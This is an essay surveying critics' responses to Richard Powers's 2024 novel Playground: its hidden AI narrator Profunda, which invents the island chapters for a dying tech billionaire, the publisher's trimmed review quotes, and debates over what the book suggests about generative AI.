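# How critics received Richard Powers's novel Playground and its AI narrator

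## The novel, its hidden narrator and its reviews

*Playground* (2024) is the fourteenth novel by the American writer Richard Powers. It combines the life of a dying technology billionaire with the story of a small Pacific island and a vote on its future. Near the end, the reader learns that a fictional artificial intelligence wrote every chapter the billionaire does not narrate.

Powers was born in Illinois in 1957 and worked as a programmer before he turned to fiction. He won the National Book Award for *The Echo Maker* (2006) and the Pulitzer Prize for *The Overstory* (2018), a novel about forests. He has written about thinking machines since *Galatea 2.2* (1995), in which a writer named Richard Powers helps teach literature to a neural network.

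### Four characters and a vote

Todd Keane, the billionaire, grows up in Evanston, a rich suburb of Chicago, the only child of a trader who teaches him board games mostly by beating him at them. He later founds Playground, a social media platform that turns everything its users do into a game and pays them in its own currency. Harrison (2024), in *Playground by Richard Powers*, points out that Powers sets Todd's life alongside the last fifty years of AI research. At 57, Todd learns that he has dementia with Lewy bodies, which will cause hallucinations and memory loss.

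His great friend and rival is Rafi Young, a Black student from the South Side of Chicago whom he meets at a Jesuit high school. They play chess and then Go, Todd for the logic and Rafi for the drama. At the University of Illinois they both fall in love with Ina Aroita, an art student who grew up on naval bases across the Pacific, and she becomes Rafi's girlfriend. According to Regina Marler in The New York Review of Books, the friendship ends when Todd tells Ina things about Rafi's childhood that Rafi had kept private, and Rafi cuts him off. By then Rafi has already given Todd the idea the platform depends on, that using it should feel like play. Years later Rafi writes to demand payment for the idea, and Todd settles out of court.

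Evie Beaulieu is a generation older than the other three. She is a French-Canadian oceanographer who tested a prototype aqualung at the bottom of a pool in 1947, when she was twelve. Powers based much of her story on the life of the marine explorer Sylvia Earle. As a boy, Todd read Evie's book for young people, *Clearly It Is Ocean*, and fell for both the sea and the author.

The island is Makatea, a real place in French Polynesia where foreign companies mined phosphate until 1966, leaving a landscape of pits. In the novel it has 82 residents. Rafi, now a schoolteacher, lives there with Ina and their two adopted children, and Evie, at 92, has come to study the reef. A group of Californian investors wants to use Makatea as a base for seasteading, the building of permanent floating settlements at sea outside the control of existing states, and the islanders hold a referendum on the plan. The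 investors send Profunda, an AI built by Todd's company, to help the islanders decide. With surprising candor, it tells them that the factories would probably damage the natural environment and that the money would bring a clinic and a high school. Rafi learns from Profunda that Todd is one of the investors, suspects revenge, and campaigns against the plan, which passes by one vote.

### The reveal

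Powers tells all this in two kinds of chapter. Todd's chapters are in the first person, set in italics and addressed to someone he calls "you". The chapters about Evie, Rafi, Ina and the island are in the third person and in ordinary type. For most of the book, Powers doesn't explain how Todd's lost friend, the woman they both loved and the author of Todd's favourite childhood book all ended up on the same tiny island.

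The first clue is that Todd addresses a "you." Early on, he says of a boyhood fantasy of breathing underwater, "I've never told anyone but you." A reader could take the listener for a doctor or a biographer, but it gradually becomes clear that Todd is talking to Profunda. Marler notes that Powers had tried a version of this arrangement before, in *Galatea 2.2*, where the character named Richard Powers begins to tell his life story to a neural network.

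Then the two kinds of chapter start to disagree. Todd says that Rafi and Ina "should have ended up together", although the reader has by then spent many pages with them as a married couple. In the last pages he settles the matter. Rafi never left Urbana, the university town in Illinois. He died there of a heart attack, not long before Todd began to talk, and left his money to Ina. Evie has been dead for twenty years, so she cannot have cast a vote on Makatea either. (The dates agree: a girl of twelve in 1947 would turn 92 in about 2027, and a death twenty years earlier puts her in her early seventies.)

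The island events that the reader took as real are therefore scenes that Profunda made up for Todd at his request. Cooperman (2024), in *Richard Powers Makes Your Brain His Playground*, explains this most clearly. Todd wanted Rafi alive again, so he fed the AI his memories, documents, photographs and social media, and then everybody else's, to make it more powerful. On this account, Todd's chapters are the input from which the AI produced the third-person chapters. Mia Levitin, in *Playground by Richard Powers*, for The Irish Times, traces the wish to Rafi, who had dreamed of resurrecting the dead after reading about the "common task" that the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov set for humanity.

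Todd is delighted with the result. "You've watched us play. And now you're playing us," he tells the AI. Maitzen (2025) took her title, *Playing Us*, from this passage. Todd then asks Profunda to finish the story.

In the ending it supplies, Todd arrives at Makatea on a yacht piloted by an AI. Rafi and Ina see how ill he is and understand that he has not come for revenge. He dies and leaves his fortune to Ina, who pays for the improvements the islanders had hoped to get from the investors. Since they no longer need the investors' money, the islanders overturn the result of the referendum. Ina and Evie discuss how to spend the rest on protecting the oceans, and the islanders bury Todd at sea with one of Ina's sculptures. Nearly everything in this ending grants Todd a wish, from the forgiveness to the burial at sea. The bequest at least has a basis in the novel's real events, in which Rafi,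 not Todd, left Ina his money.

Within the novel, Todd's life, his company, his friendship with Rafi and their quarrel all happened, as far as his account can be trusted given his disease. Evie lived, dived and wrote her book, but the chapters about her are Profunda's reconstruction. The reunion on Makatea and the vote as the reader sees it are part of the story Profunda tells. At least one reviewer attributes Todd's own chapters to the AI too, but the italics seem meant to distinguish his voice from the AI's, which counts against that reading.

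Summaries of the novel conflict, mainly because of the reveal. The publisher's description on W. W. Norton's *Playground* page and the one from The Booker Prizes both have all four characters meet on Makatea. That is the plot of Profunda's story, presented as the plot of the book. Marler calls Todd "the novel's narrator" and finds his omniscience odd, then mentions "a distinct slap to complacent readers" near the end without explaining it. Cooperman complains that several reviewers "had not grasped the ending at all". Some of them may have understood it and chosen not to reveal it, as reviewers of a new novel usually do, so it is hard to tell who misread it.

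Other conflicts are simple mistakes. In *Richard Powers' latest epic*, for the Los Angeles Times, David L. Ulin writes that Ina moves to Illinois from Makatea. Kirkus Reviews' *Playground* instead describes her as a Navy child born in Hawaii to a Tahitian mother, which fits Norton's account of her upbringing.

### Prizes and film rights

The judges of the Booker Prize, the main British award for fiction in English, longlisted *Playground* before it was published. *Booker Prize announces 13 books on 'glorious' longlist* (Rosseinsky, 2024) reported the selection on 30 July 2024, eight weeks before Norton's American edition went on sale on 24 September. The judges had chosen the thirteen books from 156 novels, according to The Booker Prizes. On 16 September they cut the list to six and dropped Powers. Samantha Harvey won on 12 November with *Orbital*.

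*Playground* was one of six fiction finalists for the Kirkus Prize, an American award worth $50,000. Texas State Library's *Kirkus Prize Finalists 2024* records that the finalists were announced on 28 August. Percival Everett's *James* won on 16 October, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Kirkus Announces 2024 Prize Winners* (2024). Everett is also one of the novelists whose praise for Powers appears on Norton's page. Norton also reports that *Playground* was longlisted for the 2025 Mark Twain American Voice in Literature Award.

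The Booker judges mainly admired the nature writing. They called the novel "characterful, capacious and engaging" and ended by praising Powers's gift for showing "the magic and mystery of the natural world". Their full comment, in The Booker Prizes' *What our judges said about the Booker Prize 2024 longlist*, opens with a sentence in which artificial intelligence "poses threats as well as promises" while the islanders prepare to vote. Norton quotes the comment without that sentence, and the one-line version on The Booker Prizes' page for the novel doesn't mention AI either. Even in the full comment, the judges treat AI as one of the islanders' problems and don't mention that it narrates their story. The book was not yet published and its narrator's identity was a secret, so the omission isn't evidence that they missed the reveal or thought it unimportant.

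Warner Bros. bought the film rights in March 2026. Timothée Chalamet was among the producers and the front-runner for the lead role, although The A.V. Club's *Warner Bros. lands rights to Playground with Timothée Chalamet eyed to star* adds that the studio had not officially cast anyone.

### The verdicts, and what the publisher made of them

Most reviewers liked the book. Book Marks, a website that collects excerpts from reviews, has sixteen for *Playground*, and only three lean negative. The count is a rough guide because the excerpts are short and selected, but it matches the general opinion in the major papers.

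Ron Charles of the Washington Post gave the novel one of its warmest reviews, calling it "mind-blowing" and its resolution "astonishing". Yagnishsing Dawoor, in the Observer, wrote of "true, indisputable greatness". Alexandra Jacobs, in the New York Times, found it an enchanting introduction to Powers's work and said the late twist might leave readers short of breath. McAlpin (2024), reviewing for the American broadcaster NPR, noticed "audible creaks" as Powers brought the strands together, but thought the twist "sly" and "disturbing" and the climax deeply affecting. The trade magazine's review, Publishers Weekly's *Playground*, called the novel "dazzling if somewhat disjointed".

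Ulin, by contrast, enjoyed the opening but ultimately found the book "oddly unsatisfying". Levitin thought the characters and dialogue had not improved to make up for the simpler style, and judged the twist "visible from a nautical mile away". Maitzen, a critic writing on her blog some months later, did not like the novel at all.

The review excerpts on Norton's page leave out critics' reservations about the novel, as one would expect from a publisher. Fuller versions of several reviews are easy to find, so readers can check what was cut.

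| Reviewer | What Norton quotes | What Norton leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Randy Boyagoda, The Atlantic | "Unexpected and genuinely fascinating" | Until that point the two kinds of chapter feel "by turns overlong and undercooked" |
| Alexandra Jacobs, New York Times | An entry point that "swings open easily" | "with just a few creaks" |
| Xan Brooks, The Guardian | "Ambitious, rapturous"; "A fabulous exploration" | "Rambling"; and that the book "works best as" an exploration |
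| McAlpin, NPR | "Brims with love for humanity and the planet" | The "audible creaks" |
| LeClair, Open Letters Review | "An impressive and warm-hearted book" | The suggestion that it is "not one of his very best" |

Most of these cuts remove a reservation from a review that was favourable anyway. The cut to Boyagoda's review matters most, because Norton prints his praise without the objection it depends on. The chapters seemed poor to him until the reveal gave him a reason for it.

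Norton quotes Tom LeClair as calling Powers "the greatest living American novelist". In the text on his own site, in *Monsterpieces*, LeClair writes "practicing" instead of "living", and he excludes Don DeLillo as silent and Thomas Pynchon as "gone soft". Both men were alive when he wrote, so the change of word alters the claim. LeClair may have revised the sentence when he reprinted the review, in which case Norton quoted him correctly.

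Norton's extract from Ulin's review reverses his verdict. It quotes the fragments "Exhilarating", "intoxicating" and "sprawling parable of a book". The first comes from a sentence that begins with "Initially", and the review's headline likewise ends with "At first". The second is sincere praise for the pleasure of getting lost in Powers's prose, but it comes from the same opening section. The third comes from the review's harshest sentence, in which Ulin complains that the characters too often read like archetypes, moved about by the hand of the author, "or the player's", with no urgency of their own.

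Ulin never mentions that an AI composed the island chapters. He criticizes Evie's end as "ungrounded in actuality" and blames Powers, though the description is literally true within the fiction.

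## Does the AI narrator excuse the novel's weaknesses?

Ulin blamed Powers for characters who seem to move at somebody else's command. Randy Boyagoda and Jeannette Cooperman saw much the same faults but concluded that Powers had included them deliberately. They read the clichés, thin characters and false dialogue in *Playground* as his way of making the third-person chapters seem written by a machine. This AI-authorship defence would make the most common complaints about the book evidence of its cleverness.

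### The defence

Cooperman took the argument from Boyagoda's review in The Atlantic. Boyagoda calls the AI's share of the book "incoherent, cliched, cloying, and condescending", which is harsher than most of the hostile reviews. But he says it all makes sense as the novel an AI might write if "a misanthropic genius loner" had developed the AI. In the excerpt from his review on Book Marks, he agrees that the story sounds like "fantasy fiction for rich white people" and says the reveal of the AI narrator explains why. The fantasy belongs to Todd, a rich white man who wants his dead friend alive on a beautiful island and ready to forgive him. A machine writing to please him would be likely to make the islanders noble and the friend lovable.

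Cooperman finished the book afraid that she had only half understood the ending, so she went online, where she found people on Reddit complaining that the Chicago part got Black people wrong. She had thought the slang "a little over the top" herself, but had assumed Rafi was teasing his rich white friend. After reading Boyagoda, she decided that the dialogue was the AI's best guess at how Black people talk. She says the AI described the islanders in "romantic, worshipful cliches" because its source material contained them. Powers, she writes, "salted his novel with distortions" to show how the material people feed AI shapes its portrayal of them.

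The novel supports this more than Cooperman mentions. Flaunt's *Richard Powers*, an interview, comes with a passage from Todd's chapters in which he remembers thinking that, to bring back the dead, he needed posts from another million users, better ways of keeping people logged in and telling their life stories, and a machine that could explain those stories to him. So Profunda learned about people from a website where they were competing for points, and might well write stock characters as a result.

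A good novelist can also have reason to write badly when the narrator would. A stiff, evasive butler narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989), and readers don't generally fault Ishiguro for the stiff prose.

Harrison used a looser version of the idea. He wasn't sure that all the relationships rang true, particularly where race was involved, as in the island debate and Todd's friendship with Rafi. He followed this with "But then, this is also a novel of unreliable narration", meaning that the reader has reason to doubt its narrators. He found the ending "usefully challenging". He claimed that the reader's view of the characters depends heavily on how the book ends, but not that Powers wrote anything badly on purpose.

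In *Electric sheep*, Burns thought *Playground* was the kind of novel a very sophisticated AI might produce after digesting everything Powers had written. That would explain the echoes of *The Overstory*, which also has a woman scientist with an influential book and an ailing, solitary technology genius. Burns didn't treat this explanation as an excuse. He still found parts of the novel stale and called it "a lesser work".

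### Who wrote Rafi's lines?

The defence can apply only to chapters that Profunda wrote, and the dialogue that critics most dislike seems to be in the others.

Mark Athitakis gives the clearest examples of the novel's weak dialogue in *on Playground, a novel by Richard Powers*, published in On the Seawall. He complains that Rafi perpetually talks in "a blend of streetwise and nerd". Rafi introduces Todd to Go with "Brace yourself, mofo. You ready to head through the wardrobe?" (presumably the wardrobe that leads to Narnia). Athitakis also quotes a conversation in which an earnest summary of the "Common Task", Fyodorov's plan to defeat death, gets the reply "Well. Fuck me with a garden hose." He thinks such exchanges would sound tin-eared "even on the geekiest message boards".

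The lines Athitakis quotes are almost certainly from Todd's chapters, because both conversations belong to the friends' school and college years, which Todd narrates. Kirkus Reviews places chess, Go and college in Todd's account, and Levitin says that most of Todd's italicized memories involve Rafi. In the passage that Flaunt printed, Todd recalls the "curious book" about resurrection that Rafi once showed him. If Rafi is explaining Fyodorov, as seems likely, the garden hose line is Todd's own.

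Cooperman correctly describes the italic sections as Todd coaching the AI through the story. But the slang she remembered was from Rafi's talk with Todd, so she is blaming the AI for lines that Todd supplied, by her own account of the italics.

Some of the Chicago material may still be Profunda's. Marler quotes, without objecting to it, a line from Rafi's father, a firefighter who drilled his son in reading from early childhood: "A black man's gotta read twice as good as any white". Todd wasn't there, so the speech more probably comes from a third-person chapter, where a machine could have assembled it from many other fathers' speeches.

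Maitzen found Todd's narration worse than the rest, and "not theoretically excusable" on the ground that AI can't write good fiction. She thought it read like the work of a writer with a deadline going through the motions. She called Rafi "the worst cliché of all" and his exchanges with Todd "almost excruciatingly inauthentic". She considered whether the bad dialogue could be Todd's fault, but gave up on that explanation and asked how many such excuses she was supposed to invent for the book.

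A stronger version of this defence starts with Todd, who admits that other people puzzle him. He might remember Rafi as a type because he never understood him, and Profunda, working from Todd's memories, would have copied that type into the Makatea story. That would explain why Rafi sounds false in both halves of the book. But the cliché would then originate with Todd, so the defence would no longer be about AI.

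Todd's illness does less to excuse the novel's weaknesses. David Starkey, who has known people with Lewy body dementia, complains in *Playground by Richard Powers* (California Review of Books) that Todd is much too articulate for someone in its late stages. He cites Todd's mention of "rogue alpha-synuclein proteins" while describing a hallucination, and finds this hard to believe even with Profunda helping Todd to compose. If Profunda also wrote Todd's chapters, that could explain his fluency, but the reveal would lose its support if those chapters were invented too, because they are the reader's only evidence that Rafi died in Urbana.

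Some of the criticism about race concerns the book's design, which the choice of narrator can't excuse. Harrison calls the two boys "a schematic contrast of class, race and worldview". Athitakis objects that the friends match the black and white stones of Go, which in turn match the stones the islanders vote with, though he accidentally swaps the two men's races. The vote is part of Profunda's story, but the friendship between a rich white programmer and a poor Black poet is part of Todd's life, so Powers is responsible for it. McAlpin, however, thought Powers captured the cultural gulfs between the two "with sensitivity", which would leave less to excuse.

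### Is Profunda's story supposed to be bad?

The defence is more convincing for the island and Evie. Maitzen found Evie "more like an animated concept" than a person, and allowed that the failure might be deliberate. Adinolfi (2026), in *Contenere il mondo (sommerso) in una pagina*, her review of the Italian translation, describes several flaws that would suit a machine author. She says that the characters are either very like those of *The Overstory* or entirely typecast, that the lists of sea creatures slow the story down, and that the similes comparing life on land with life in the water are clumsy for so skilled a writer and grow more predictable from chapter to chapter. She never mentions that the AI narrator wrote most of those similes, and she might have judged them differently if she had considered this.

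Most critics' favourite pages are also in the third-person chapters. Athitakis, Starkey and Maitzen all prefer the underwater scenes to the rest. If Powers had wanted to show that a machine writes worse than a man, he would hardly have given these scenes to the machine instead of Todd. Cooperman calls the sea writing the most lyrical she has ever read and credits Powers with it, but she attributes the dialogue and the islanders to the AI. The same narrator tells both parts, so she needs a reason for dividing the work this way other than which parts she liked.

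Near the end, Todd praises the story to Profunda. "Every mechanical algorithm has vanished in compassion and empathy", he says in a passage that Maitzen quotes at the head of her review, and he adds that Profunda grasps irony better than he ever did. If the story is meant to be cloying and condescending, Todd's praise is mistaken.

Todd Keane may well be wrong. He isn't much of a reader. In the Flaunt passage he gets hold of Rafi's master's thesis on poetry by "not entirely legitimate means", reads it twice and understands very little. He also isn't a neutral judge of a story in which his dead friend forgives him. And something could grasp irony better than Todd does without grasping it well. Read this way, the scene is a cruel joke in which Todd raves about a sentimental story made only for him.

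But some critics shared Todd's admiration. McAlpin found the climax "profoundly affecting", Starkey thought the trick at the end added to its poignancy, and Athitakis, despite his complaints about the dialogue, called the close clever and affecting, particularly for Todd and Rafi. Powers could have meant to fool these critics too, but then he must have made Profunda's story good enough to move experienced critics, and Boyagoda's four adjectives no longer describe it. It seems more likely that he wanted the ending to move people, and that Todd's praise is at least partly sincere.

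### What Powers has said

Powers gave at least four interviews around publication, and he does not say in any of them that he made the characters or the dialogue bad on purpose. He says little about the narrator.

In *Richard Powers on Chronicling Our Relationship with Nature and Technology*, Jane Ciabattari asks Powers whether he had the ending in mind from the start. He answers that something unconscious in him must have understood how the parts belonged together, because they joined up as he wrote with a completeness he "could never have planned out consciously". In *Richard Powers on Catching Up with the Unconscious*, he mentions some false starts to the podcast host Mitzi Rapkin, but says that no earlier novel had "felt so much like just taking dictation". These don't sound like the answers of a writer who planted errors in the early chapters for a later revelation to explain, though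 he could have added them in revision.

Powers's comments about his characters support the same conclusion. He told Ciabattari that Rafi's troubled home and obsession with reading come directly from a man who has been his close friend for most of his adult life, and with whom he has played countless board games. "I'm forever in his debt," he says. He based much of Ina on two Pacific Islander girls he fell in love with at high school in Bangkok. He presents both characters as drawn from memory and with affection. He doesn't say where Rafi's way of talking comes from, so he may still have meant it to sound like the AI narrator's.

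Powers also told Ciabattari that he has never been to French Polynesia. He read everything he could about the Pacific and used the web for places that books cover poorly. Cooperman's explanation for the romantic portrayal of the islanders, that the AI could only use what it found, would also fit Powers.

Levitin cites a profile in The New Yorker in which Powers asked his interviewer whether *Playground* had made him cry. Levitin wrote that readers probably wouldn't cry. An author can hope for tears and plant clichés in the same book, but it is an odd combination.

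### Could any fault count against the book?

Maitzen asked for "a bit of a signal" so that readers could be sure which failings were the AI's and which were Powers's own. Powers does leave clues to the reveal, but they show only that Profunda has invented events, not that it has written them badly. Ishiguro's readers can judge his butler's account against what other characters say to him. In *Playground*, the natural comparison would be with Todd's narration in the italic chapters. If Rafi sounded like a real person there and like a stereotype on the island, readers could attribute the stereotype to the AI. The critics who dislike Rafi's lines report no such difference, and their examples come from Todd's chapters.

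Knowing about the AI does not always help either. Levitin saw the twist coming early, so she presumably read many of the chapters with a fair idea that the AI was narrating, and she still faulted the characterization and the dialogue. She compared the book's shallow feeling to a machine that has merely "learned the game of being human". Maitzen says that even if Powers made Evie lifeless on purpose, that would not make up for the "deadening experience" of reading her story. Boyagoda, who makes the best case for the device, comes close to agreeing, since he thinks readers would be better off knowing about it in advance. Cooperman quotes him as saying that he gave the ending away partly because doing so meant "placing fewer demands on their patience" than Powers does.

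Without some limit, the defence can explain away any complaint. A defender can attribute clichés in the third-person chapters to the AI, clichés in Todd's chapters to Todd, and anything good to Powers. The same argument would excuse any bad book with an AI narrator. The defence is meaningful only if evidence can count against it, and some evidence does. The same kinds of fault appear in chapters the AI didn't write. Critics also find them in an earlier book, *The Overstory*, which has no such narrator. Athitakis complains of "fuzzy romanticism" in its closing chapters.

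Several critics offer more ordinary explanations for the weaknesses of *Playground*, which may be wrong but apply to the whole novel, whichever narrator is speaking. Levitin suspects that Powers, after years of hearing that his novels were too brainy, overcorrected and wrote for the mass market. Athitakis thinks Powers is "speaking simplistically because, in a way, he's speaking desperately" about the state of the oceans.

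The reveal of the AI narrator gives a good reason for the Makatea story to flatter Todd, including its saintly islanders and the speed with which everybody forgives him. It doesn't excuse Rafi's dialogue in Todd's chapters.

### Reviews that kept the secret

Few reviews take part in this dispute, because a critic can't argue either side without revealing that an AI wrote the island chapters. Harrison's "But then" goes about as far as a reviewer can without giving this away. Athitakis complains about the dialogue and later praises the ending "without giving too much away", but never says whether one affects the other. Ron Charles, in the excerpt on Book Marks, described "a dying planet reconceived by artificial intelligence", which nearly reveals the whole secret, though only someone who had finished the book would notice. Boyagoda, Cooperman and Maitzen could argue about the device because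 they were willing to spoil it. Cooperman called her spoilers "deserved" and "maybe even a tad vengeful".

She was also annoyed with reviewers who she thought had missed the ending altogether, but she named none of them. The Medical Humanities Review's *Playground by Richard Powers* may be one such review. It seems to describe AI in the novel as "more of a gadget play than an active player in the narrative", which is strange because an AI narrates half the book.

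Powers knew he had made the novel hard to review. When Dorothy Woodend interviewed him for The Tyee, a Canadian news site, he told her, "I'd be interested to see how you're going to write about it." Woodend wrote in *Richard Powers Is the Writer We Need Now* (2024) that the novel has several twists and that not everything is as it first appears.

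## What critics think the novel says about generative AI

Reviewers who kept the AI narrator secret still described what they thought Powers believed about AI, and their readings range from cautious hope to fear for humanity. They disagree partly because some ask whether a machine could write a good story, while others ask who would own the machine.

### Could a machine write this?

Harrison first suggests that generative tools would struggle to copy a writer like Powers, then says Powers himself seems unsure that this will always be true. He finds the reasons in the boys' arguments about games. Todd sees chess as "actions and patterns and deterministic consequences", while Rafi sees a story in it, "an epic work in progress". If Rafi is right, a computer that masters chess has mastered a simple kind of storytelling. Go demands more creative play, so a computer that beats the best human players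 at it has gone further, and today's text generators go further still. After each advance, people decide that the real test is something else. According to Harrison, this habit makes Powers doubt that machines are inherently incapable of art that is "rich, robust, and convincing", as one character puts it.

Success at chess is weak evidence that a machine can tell stories. A program can win by calculating moves, which is how Todd sees the game, without finding any story in it. The moving goalposts are better evidence, because they show how often people have been wrong about what machines can't do. Readers who loved the diving scenes learn that, in the novel, an AI wrote them, but since Powers actually wrote them, they show only that he can imagine good machine fiction, not that a machine could produce it.

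Maitzen wondered whether Powers had made the novel dull to show that AI can't write good fiction. Researchers have since tested how readers judge AI's writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 choices between excerpts by expert human writers and by AI. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing about eightfold for quality, while the general readers favoured the AI. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that both groups preferred the AI's writing once the researchers had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a particular author's books. The gap between the two groups on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, possibly because the extra training removed the clichés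 and awkward phrases that had given the AI away. The trained readers' choices therefore fit the idea that AI can't write good fiction before the fine-tuning, but not after it. However, these readers judged only excerpts, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of blind verdicts on short stories, notes that its own findings may not apply to longer fiction.

### Labatut and the case for hope

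Athitakis compares *Playground* with *The Maniac* (2023), by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut, which also deals with Go. In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and Lee retired three years later. Labatut treats the match as a sign that humanity's position has become precarious, and writes of "a new and terrible beauty, a logic more powerful than reason". Athitakis calls Labatut an heir to Powers because both write about scientific genius. But Labatut's geniuses are crushed by their own thoughts, while Powers has spent his career insisting that humanity can pull through.

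Athitakis reads the ending of *Playground* in the same spirit. People do well when they can tell a hopeful story, such as Evie's book for children or Rafi's dream of resurrection, and technology might help them write a better one, "as if plugging the whole of society into ChatGPT". He isn't sure he believes this, and phrases it as a question ending in "maybe?" He adds that Labatut would doubt it, and quotes a Harper's essay in which Labatut urges people to step back from AI and listen to their own imagination, a "feral territory" that offers refuge from rationality. Athitakis replies that for Powers, AI is feral territory too, and the imagination should be free to play there.

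He had to leave out the fact that matters most to his argument, which is that a piece of technology does write the story. That fact makes his reading more plausible, but Profunda writes for one dying man who owns the company that built it, which is very different from helping a whole society find a better story.

### Who owns the machine?

Cooperman takes the same ending as a warning. She borrows Boyagoda's description of Todd as a misanthropic genius loner and asks her readers to consider what a nation would be like if such men held enough political power. Then she asks "what culture might look like if its stories came from AIs" that these men had developed. She thinks Profunda writes in clichés, but her warning would still apply if it wrote superbly, because more people would want its stories and its owner would have more influence over readers.

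Cooperman and Athitakis both quote Todd's line that people make things they hope will be bigger than themselves and are then "desolate when that's what they become". Athitakis thinks it describes a bet that humanity might lose but should still make. Cooperman reads it as pessimism, which she thinks Powers counters with Evie's love of the living world.

Regina Marler, in The New York Review of Books, is more interested in how Todd got his material. His platform starts as a simple site for sharing knowledge and grows into "a full-fledged country", and users lose more control over their own lives with every update. Marler says Powers notices how casually AI's supporters treat the people who will lose their jobs, but that he seems more worried about how readily everyone accepts a second life online and about "the data and control we surrender with each click or like".

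The reveal would support her argument, but she doesn't use it. Todd lost Rafi's friendship by betraying his privacy. After Rafi's death, when Rafi can't object, Todd betrays that privacy again by giving what he knows to a machine.

Ulin thinks Powers hardly takes a side. He sees the novel as stuck between technology's seemingly unlimited abilities and the tunnel vision of its creators, an opposition he says Powers has handled with more nuance before. Even when the technology business helps to destroy Todd and Rafi's friendship, he writes, Powers "remains oddly neutral, even distanced". Ulin complains that the conflict never comes to life, though he doesn't ask Powers for an answer.

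Ulin does quote one line that is far from neutral, about "the machines that would doom us", which "cut their teeth by watching humans play". Marler quotes the full sentence, which begins "It made perfect sense to me". Here "me" is Todd, but Ulin introduces the line with "Powers writes" and replaces "to me" with an ellipsis, so a character's opinion looks like the author's.

Todd also declares that the Age of Humans is coming to an end and tells Profunda that people won't survive the ingenuity it has learned from them. He signs a real petition from 2023 that calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. He agrees with every word of it, while his own team works faster than ever. In an academic article on the novel, Jay A. Labinger concludes from the reversal at the end that, compared with the dangers facing the oceans, AI may "prove to be the greater threat".

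But Todd also praises Profunda for its compassion. He makes both the most hopeful and the most frightening statements about AI in the novel, and Powers includes no wiser character to choose between them. A reader looking for the author's verdict could reasonably call the novel neutral on AI.

### A false story that comforts

McAlpin was both disturbed and moved by the ending. gwcoffey (2025), a blogger who has programmed since the age of ten and now has doubts about what computers do to human expression, found the book "deeply moving, concerning, and honest". The ending gives good grounds for both reactions.

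Profunda's story comforts Todd, who is lonely and dying, without tricking him, since he knows that Rafi is dead. People have always turned to fiction for this kind of comfort, and the machine does him some good by providing it.

The story is alarming because Profunda uses it to supply forgiveness that only Rafi could give. Todd wrote to Rafi for years, and in the passage Flaunt printed he says that none of his emails were answered. Todd's disease will also make him hallucinate, so he may soon be unable to distinguish the story from his memories. Unlike Todd, readers aren't told at first that the AI made up the events on the island. They believe it for most of a long novel before finding out how easily an AI convinced them.

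An essay in The New York Review of Books gives a real example of the same weakness, involving *Playground* itself. *Bad Readers* posted a line in which a character in the novel grumbles about "an artificial nanny app", and a reader replied that ChatGPT had attributed it to Dave Eggers's *The Circle*. When the essayist tried the chatbots, ChatGPT confidently named Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot*, and Google's Gemini suggested *The Expanse* by James S. A. Corey. A day later, ChatGPT said it couldn't find the source. The essayist complains that the AI industry has put plausibility ahead of truth.

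Making up plausible things is a serious fault in a reference tool, but it is part of a novelist's work. The same essay calls Profunda, the AI in *Playground*, "a beautiful vision" and quotes Todd telling it about its "grandfather", a chatbot that "tended to hallucinate" and "always promised to do better". Profunda still makes things up, but Todd now wants it to.

### "Many of them plagiarized"

When Todd wonders how Profunda learned to write so well, he tells it, "You've read a million novels, many of them plagiarized." He could mean that novelists steal from one another, in which case the AI is only doing what writers do. He could also be admitting that somebody copied the books without permission to train it. Maitzen puts the passage at the top of her review but doesn't discuss this line.

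Harrison addresses the issue more directly through another of Todd's remarks. Todd's basic answer to Rafi's claim on the platform is "All inventions come from everywhere", so what counts is the remix. Harrison finds the same idea in the acknowledgments, where Powers thanks a list of authors and "the myriad others whose work and play are recombined in this book's genes". This description of Powers's own novel would also suit Profunda's.

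Powers is open about what he borrowed. He used Sylvia Earle's life for Evie, and he told Ciabattari that a passage by Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who dives, inspired one of the book's central scenes. By contrast, Todd's view that inventions come from everywhere conveniently implies that he owes nobody in particular, and he settled with Rafi only after Rafi demanded payment.

Powers can thank his sources by name, but an AI that recombines novels may also be unable to identify the authors it borrowed from. *Bad Readers* explains that language models store statistical relationships between words instead of the texts themselves, which is why the chatbots could produce a convincing account of Powers's sentence without identifying him as its author.

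### What Powers says about AI

Powers has been writing about AI for thirty years. Marler links the reveal to *Galatea 2.2*, Powers's reworking of the Pygmalion myth, in which a neural network called Helen hears the fictional Powers's life story. Burns describes how Helen learns to analyse the classic works that the fictional Powers reads to it. The fictional Powers narrates that novel, whereas in *Playground* a man tells his life to a machine and the machine writes most of the book. Powers told Liu, in *Where to start with Richard Powers*, that ChatGPT does nothing that the AI in *Galatea 2.2* doesn't do. Liu reads *Playground* as a story about well-meaning inventors who lose control of what they invent. That fits Todd's social media platform better than it fits Profunda, which gives him exactly the story he asked for.

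In interviews about *Playground*, Powers's view of what machines can do comes closest to Harrison's. He told Rapkin that people are adding "new and unprecedented, powerful agents into the equation of life" while destroying much of the living world, and that a story about being alive now has to include both. He told Flaunt that the present will be "the great holy terror for humanity" if humans insist on being the whole story, but that the world becomes "almost insanely interesting" if they accept that they aren't the only ones who can make meaning.

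Powers has little patience with the industry's promises, though. In the same Flaunt interview, he mocks people in Silicon Valley who are waiting for the singularity, the point at which technology outruns human knowledge, because they expect it to defeat death. He says that everything becomes "infinitely dearer" once people give up that hope. Todd, who builds a machine to raise the dead, never gives it up. In NPR's *Richard Powers' new book is filled with awe* (2024), Powers tells Ari Shapiro that he had grown more aware of how much Silicon Valley's products matter to "new forms of capitalism and new forms of colonialism". This remark is closer to Marler's and Cooperman's worries than to the optimism that Athitakis found.

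Powers doesn't choose between hope and fear when interviewers invite him to. *Richard Powers on What We Do to the Earth* (2024), a blog post that quotes his New Yorker profile, reports that he answered "all of them" when asked whether to feel awe, delight or terror. In *‘I no longer have to save the world’*, a Guardian interview reposted by AOL, he says humans are "about to be hemmed in by both sides", by very old and very new evolution.

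Powers expects the change to reach his own work. When Ciabattari asked what he was writing next, he said he had a new story underway but wasn't sure he would go on publishing as he does now. He told her that "the whole world of creation is about to change" and that the next few years would bring "mind-boggling creations" that people may not be ready for. He didn't mention AI by name.

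## What the reveal does to the ocean story

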